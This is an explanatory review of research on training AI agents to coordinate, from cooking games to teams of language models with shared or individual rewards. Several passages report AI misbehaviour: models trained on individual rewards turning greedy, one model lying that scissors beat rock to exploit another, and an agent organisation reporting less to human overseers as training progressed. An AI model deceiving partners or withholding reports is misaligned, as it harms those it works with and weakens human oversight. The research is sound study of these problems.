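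In the simpler of the two button kitchens, ordinary self-play scored 154 with training partners and −55 in cross-play. Wider starting situations raised the cross-play score to −17, Other-Play to 4 and Fictitious Co-Play to 46. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in four of the six new kitchens, but never exceeded 46. It also had a small gap in that kitchen, 22 points, mainly because it scored only 64 with its own partners. A researcher who judged methods by the gap alone would rank it too highly. (The pool of partners was fairly small, and a larger one might have helped.)

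Two other kitchens have no button, and the cooks learn only whether each delivery was correct. No fixed policy can coordinate well with every partner in these kitchens, because the cooks have to agree on signals while they play. None of the four methods managed this reliably.

### Different code, and teams with two people

Separate companies would write different code as well as use different seeds. Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents for a cooperative game called Yokai with 22 versions of the training code, which differed in details such as the network's size and how fast it learned. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Testing across seeds alone therefore seems adequate for this method and game. But all the agents trained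 with Other-Play, as if every company had agreed on it beforehand, so the result does not extend to people or to partners trained another way.

Studies with people are also starting to test teams larger than pairs. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) had 30 participants play Overcooked in teams of two people and one machine. They argue that training with varied partners is not enough when rewards are rare, because agents may never discover good ways of working together. Their method rewards agents for influencing their teammates during training, then steers play towards the stronger patterns the agents have found. It improved team performance compared with the other methods they tested.

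Most trials with people pair them with an agent only briefly. Strouse and colleagues used one-minute games, and the 40 participants in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) played six rounds, each with a different agent. A person and an agent that worked together for weeks could develop their own conventions, which might make a rigid agent more tolerable or an adaptable one more useful.

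On this evidence, when a task has several good solutions, joint training by itself produces a way of working that suits only the agents trained together, even if they share their whole reward. When a task has only one sensible solution, as Cramped Room seems to, joint training also produces agents that can work with unfamiliar partners. Training with varied partners and varied tasks can help agents work with a wider range of partners, but so far it has done so mainly in small games whose variations the designer could anticipate. An engineer who plans to add a person or another supplier's machine to a team should therefore test that combination directly, because a high score within the original team is weak evidence of how well the new one will perform.

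## Language-model agents trained separately and together

Developers increasingly build teams from language models that were trained mostly individually. Reinforcement learning treats the text a model writes as a series of actions. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and an update makes the words in high-scoring attempts more probable. In a multi-agent set-up, several models, or several copies of one model, exchange messages while working on the same task, each with its own instructions and record of events.

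Most of the newer methods do not use a critic. They run each task several times and compare each run's score with the group's average, often dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. After this division, if two of four runs succeed, the successful runs have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. Under a shared reward, every agent in a run receives the same advantage, even one whose work was useless. The figures for all these methods come from their developers.

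### Teams of models without joint training

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse language models perform when they have to pool what they know. They built problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code. For each problem, they looked for a set of facts that settles the answer only if none is missing. Then either one model received all the facts, or several participants received one fact each and a coordinator questioned them in turn before deciding.

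Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were divided among a team than when a single model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the participants had to find their facts in the original documents. GPT-5.5 had solved every problem at least once when given all the facts, so the choice of problems may have slightly favoured the single model. Even so, the first drop is mostly due to the difficulty of communicating, because the facts and the scoring stayed the same.

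The best way to organise the conversation depended on how the facts were distributed among the team. In the legal problems, when every member knew one of the facts, letting each speaker choose who spoke next worked 3.9 points better than having everyone answer at once, but it worked 9.8 points worse when the team included a member who knew none.

Zarov et al. also ran two existing models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, in the organisation software they had built for their own model. Both models scored lower on average with eight hired colleagues than alone in the same software, by 2.7 points for Nemotron 3 Super and 5.2 points for Inkling Small. Zarov et al. caution that the models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with teamwork.

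Larger models can do better with helpers than alone, even without joint training. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without helpers on BrowseComp, a set of questions that take long web searches to answer. Before being trained in this system, Ling-3-Flash got 59.0% right alone and 58.0% with helpers. Three larger models, also untrained in the system, gained between 6 and 9 points from helpers.

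### Learning to discuss an answer

*MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes MAPoRL, a method for training models to debate. Several models first answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own over further turns. A separate network, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and a multi-agent version of PPO trains all the models at once.

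In one version of the reward, model a receives at turn t

$$R_{a,t}=\frac{v_{a,t}+\sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\bar v_{t'}}{\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'-t}},$$

where $v_{a,t}$ is the verifier's score for the model's own answer, $\bar v_{t'}$ is the average score of all the models' answers in a later turn, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose one turn remains, γ is 0.5, the model's own answer scores 0.4, and the answers in the last turn average 0.8. The reward is (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.5, or about 0.53. A model can therefore gain from a mediocre answer that helps the others. In the last turn only its own score counts.

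MAPoRL's reward is partly individual and partly shared, and MAPoRL adds incentives for correcting and persuading the other models. An improvement could come from practice in debate, the shared part of the reward or the extra incentives.

Park and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. They report that training the models together improved their joint performance, including on kinds of task they had not trained on, such as mathematics problems for models trained on ANLI. In the published version, *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), the comparison is with the same models before training, so part of the gain may be better general reasoning, which a model could also have learned alone.

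Park and colleagues conclude that training a single model is not enough for effective collaboration. But their evidence for this comes from a toy game with two actions, not from a language model that trained alone by reinforcement learning. In the game, an agent can contribute a partial idea, for a small immediate reward $R_{\text{col}}$, or give a conventional answer, for a larger one, $R_{\text{ind}}$. Once the agents have contributed enough ideas, each earns the highest reward, $R_{\text{syn}}$. If a partner contributes with probability π, the two-turn version of the game favours contributing when

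$$(R_{\text{syn}}-R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi\ \ge\ R_{\text{ind}}-R_{\text{col}}.$$

With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, π must be at least 0.4.

Park and colleagues also examined games of 10 and 20 turns. An agent optimised against a fixed partner, which contributed at random 50% to 70% of the time, mostly avoided contributing. Two agents optimised against each other contributed far more. Much of this difference arises because the agent cannot make the fixed partner contribute more, and in a long game that partner may supply enough ideas by itself. The agent learned the best response to its training partner, as at the narrow gate.

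A direct test would be to train one language model alone on the same questions, for as long as the debating models were trained, and then have copies of it debate.

### Trained together for individual rewards

In MAPoRL, a model gains when the others' answers improve. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tests pairs of models that train together but each earn only their own reward. One of its three games is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions relabelled A and B to keep models from recognising it. In another, two players divide hats, books and balls that each values differently.

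The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each at 1. Each sends a message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If together they ask for more coins than there are, each receives coins in proportion to its request.

When two players split ten coins and both always ask for everything, each gets five. Those five coins are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, so the average is 27.5. If both players ask for nothing whenever they have the losing hand, the average rises to 50. When a player who always asks for everything faces one who cooperates in this way, the greedy player averages 52.5 and the cooperator averages 25. These four averages form a Prisoner's Dilemma of the kind described earlier.

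The researchers trained open models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, each against copies of itself. Every model ended up playing greedily in every game, though all of them had started out more cooperative in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to tell the truth about their hands and then ask for all the coins.

Training with a partner on individual rewards therefore taught these models to act selfishly, much as it taught the apple-gatherers to attack. The models lost any cooperative habits they had picked up from human writing.

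One remedy is to reward each model for the sum of both players' payoffs. The other, Advantage Alignment, keeps the rewards individual but changes the learning rule. Where ordinary training would use agent 1's own advantage at turn t, it uses

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k .$$

Here $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two agents' advantages, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well agent 1 has done in earlier turns, with recent turns counting for more. Training reinforces actions that benefit agent 2 if agent 1 has done well, and discourages them if agent 1 has done badly.

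Suppose an action loses agent 1 one point and gains agent 2 three points, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum over earlier turns is +1, the combined figure is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 0.5, and training makes the generous action more probable. If the sum is −1, the figure is −2.5, and training makes the action less probable. Agents can therefore learn to return both favours and harm. The rule needs the partner's advantages during training, but the trained policy acts on its own observations.

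The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times with each of these methods. The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | Same method | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Same method | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | Same method | 41.6 | 41.6 |
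| Summed reward | Individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the summed reward cooperated almost perfectly, but only when both had trained on it. Such an agent earned less against a greedy agent than another greedy agent would have. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were better protected against exploitation. They also somewhat exploited partners that always cooperated, which a designer may not want.

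In the game with hats, books and balls, Advantage Alignment agents scored 109.8 with one another, compared with 82.5 for a greedy pair. However, each agent played only with the copy from its own training run, so these scores may partly depend on conventions that agents from another run would not follow.

The method also trained each model against earlier versions of itself, as fictitious self-play does. When the researchers kept those earlier versions but removed the added term, the agents became greedy in all three training runs for each game. Training against earlier versions did not remove the conflict of interest, but it helped once the learning rule had changed. Without it, agents trained by Advantage Alignment became greedy in the division game.

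The researchers then held one player fixed and trained a new model against it. In Trust-and-Split, the new model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model given little time to reason. Sometimes the new model claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, a new model learned to cooperate, because the agent's retaliation made greed unprofitable.

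Advantage Alignment is not yet a reliable remedy. In two of its eight training runs, the agents became greedy anyway. All three runs that used the same settings on Olmo3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text. The games have only two players, so an agent can easily tell whom to punish. In a larger group, retaliation might hurt agents that had cooperated.

### One reward for a whole organisation

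If all the agents work for one developer, protection against greedy partners matters less, and the developer can give them all the same reward. Zarov and colleagues, at General Reasoning, did this with Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same policy and differ only in their instructions and what they have seen. They share files and a message board, and each can read the others' full records.

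A shared reward gives agents no reason to work in parallel if one agent could earn as much by working longer. Zarov and colleagues therefore set a deadline and counted only the reward earned before it. They chose many tasks that allow partial scores, such as the share of tests a program passes. They also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than the maximum allowed, so the experiment does not show whether the agents would have formed large teams without the penalty.

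Over 200 training updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and scores improved on 12 of them. The average covers three team sizes and a single agent, and a fifth of the training runs used a single agent, so some of the rise may reflect individual skill. Comparison with a version trained only on single-agent runs, using the same amount of computing, would show how much joint training added.

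On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a benchmark of olympiad-level proof problems, the jointly trained model scored 23.8% as a single agent and 39.0% as an organisation with up to eight hires. Because the same model produced both scores, the difference shows the effect of working as a team, not the effect of joint training. Across 16 benchmarks, the eight-hire organisation beat the single agent by an average of 3.6 points.

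An organisation also writes far more text than one agent, and writing more usually helps a language model. Zarov and colleagues controlled for this by making one agent continue until it had written as many tokens (short pieces of text) as the whole organisation. In another control, eight agents worked without communicating, and another copy of the model picked one of their answers. The averages below are calculated from the scores they reported for the 14 benchmarks on which they ran both controls.

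| How the trained model worked | Proof benchmark | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.8% | 52.2% |
| One agent, as many tokens as the eight-hire organisation | 38.8% | 55.9% |
| Eight separate attempts, one selected | 34.8% | 55.5% |
| Organisation, up to two hires | 43.7% | 56.7% |
| Organisation, up to four hires | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| Organisation, up to eight hires | 39.0% | 56.3% |

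On the proof benchmark, the extra tokens account for almost all of the eight-hire organisation's gain. The organisation beat the single agent on 11 of the 14 benchmarks. On those 11, an agent given as many tokens as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain. Counting only those 11 favours the organisation, and the agent recovered about nine tenths of the gain over all 14.

The results for smaller organisations are better evidence for teamwork. With up to four hires, the model scored 1.3 points higher on average than the single agent with the eight-hire organisation's token allowance, even though a team of that size presumably wrote less. But the difference is small, and hiring more than four agents lowered the average.

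The benefit also depends on the task. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks that a team can divide, the score rose steadily with team size, from 21.4% for one agent to 37.0% with up to eight hires. On Terminal-Bench, a coding test, the score fell from 48.3% to 41.6%.

The organisation's biggest advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated that the eight-hire organisation needed 48 minutes for a proof problem, while the single agent with the same number of tokens needed 132, assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens a second. A user who needs an answer quickly may value the time saved more than the small difference in quality.

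Some division of labour developed without individual rewards. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%, and colleagues read a lead's records 15 times as often as one another's. In the safety tests, agents almost always refused harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they reported less to human overseers as training progressed.

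### Credit for useful reports

Wu and colleagues argue that a shared reward too often reinforces the wrong behaviour in helpers. In their system, a main agent splits a research question among as many as 16 helpers, which search separately and each return a short report. The shared reward reinforces a misleading report if the team still finds the right answer, and discourages a useful report if the team misses the answer.

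Their method, LEAD-RL, adds a judge during training. The judge is another language model that knows the correct answer, and it labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. The label decides how much of the team's advantage reaches the helper:

| Report | Team advantage +1 | Team advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

A further weight reduces the helpers' advantages so that a run with many helpers does not dominate the update. The main agent always receives the full team advantage.

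Wu and colleagues describe this as filtering the team's reward rather than adding another, but in effect it rewards the judge's approval. Suppose half the runs succeed and a report has no influence on which ones do. A report the judge labels helpful still averages +0.5, and one it labels harmful averages −0.5. The baselines discussed earlier leave the team's goal unchanged, but the filter depends on the helper's own output, so it can change which behaviour training reinforces. Whether the filter serves the team's goal depends on how well the judge recognises useful work.

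To test the filter, Wu and colleagues started from a model that had learned by imitating example runs (supervised fine-tuning). They trained it further in three ways and tested each version on BrowseComp. The last column counts the steps on the longest chain of work, which limits how fast a team can finish.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
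| Supervised start | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Main agent only, helpers fixed | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Joint training, plain shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Joint training, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Joint training with shared credit ended 1.5 points below its starting point, and LEAD-RL ended about one point above it. Both differences are small, and BrowseComp has only a little over 1,200 questions, so random variation in the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points. All versions answered the same questions, so comparisons between them are more precise than that, but Wu and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor error bars.

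Training also differed in length, with 34 recorded updates for shared credit and 60 for LEAD-RL. After 30 updates, the two were almost equally accurate on the training questions, at 55.1% and 55.2%, but LEAD-RL already needed 41.5% fewer steps. The evidence is therefore stronger for the reduction in steps than for the gain in accuracy.

The quality of the reports is more informative. Under shared credit, the share of helpful reports fell by six points, as one would expect if useful helpers were penalised for failed runs. The share rose under LEAD-RL, but this is weaker evidence because the training favoured reports that met the standard used to judge helpfulness.

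Imitation contributed much more than either form of reinforcement learning. With helpers, Ling-3-Flash answered 58.0% of the questions before any of this training and 72.50% after the supervised stage. As a first step, learning from examples of good teamwork may require fewer resources than learning from a team reward.

### Does plain shared credit suffice?

Zarov and colleagues conclude that computing one advantage for the whole team is enough to train useful organisations. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the same rule appeared to make a trained team slightly worse. The two experiments differ in nearly everything that affects the strength of the learning signal.

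| | Avalon-M1-Mini | LEAD-RL experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 147 environments, many with partial scores | Research questions, marked right or wrong |
| Team | Up to nine agents that can all communicate | A main agent and up to 16 helpers that report only to it |
| Team runs per update | 3,200 at first, later up to 14,400 | About 128 |
| Updates with shared credit | 200 | 34 |
| Score before and after shared credit | 46.3% to 51.8% | 72.50% to 71.00% |
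| Comparison with individual credit | No | Yes |

Scale is the most likely explanation, because large batches reduce the noise that a shared reward adds. An update based on 3,200 runs has about a fifth of the noise of one based on 128, other things being equal. Zarov and colleagues may have averaged out this noise with large batches, while Wu and colleagues had to deal with it by other means. Partial scores would also have helped, because a team that fails a task can still learn which attempts came closer.

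The task may matter as well. Wu and colleagues' helpers work in isolation and can't correct one another, although another copy of the model checks the evidence in each report before the main agent receives it. In Avalon-M1-Mini's organisation, any agent can notice a mistake while the work is going on. Even so, teamwork worked poorly for web search. On a benchmark modelled on BrowseComp, the eight-hire organisation scored 28.0%, while eight separate attempts followed by a selection scored 35.8%.

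The two studies also made different comparisons. Zarov and colleagues compared shared credit with no reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show whether individual credit would have done even better. Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of credit, but their starting point left less room for improvement. The success of independent PPO in the StarCraft games fits the view that shared credit can work with enough experience.

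Two further experiments would help settle the matter. One would repeat Wu and colleagues' shared-credit training with 25 times as many runs per update. The other would add their filter to Avalon-M1-Mini's training and change nothing else. If the filter still helped at that scale, noise could not be the whole explanation.

### Separate policies and new problems

In both of these systems, one policy plays every role, so anything one agent learns reaches the rest. Park and colleagues also used *TeamGym* to train a coordinator and participants with separate policies. Both policies learned from a single reward, the quality of the team's final decision. The coordinator and participants developed a short routine that drew out what every participant knew, although the reward did not measure the conversation itself.

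In another experiment, the agents shared one policy and had no coordinator. Training improved their final decisions and led them to complete more of the problems. It also changed which agents spoke and whom each speaker chose to follow. On problems from FinDVer, a set of questions about company filings, greater participation brought more of the decisive facts into the conversation.

It did not do so on FinLongDocQA, a financial collection that Park and colleagues excluded from training. The agents may have learned to speak more often without learning, in general, which facts are worth passing on. That test used the participants with a shared policy, so it does not show whether the routine between the separate coordinator and participants would work on new problems. That routine may work only between agents trained together, so a further test could pair the coordinator from one training run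 with the participants from another.
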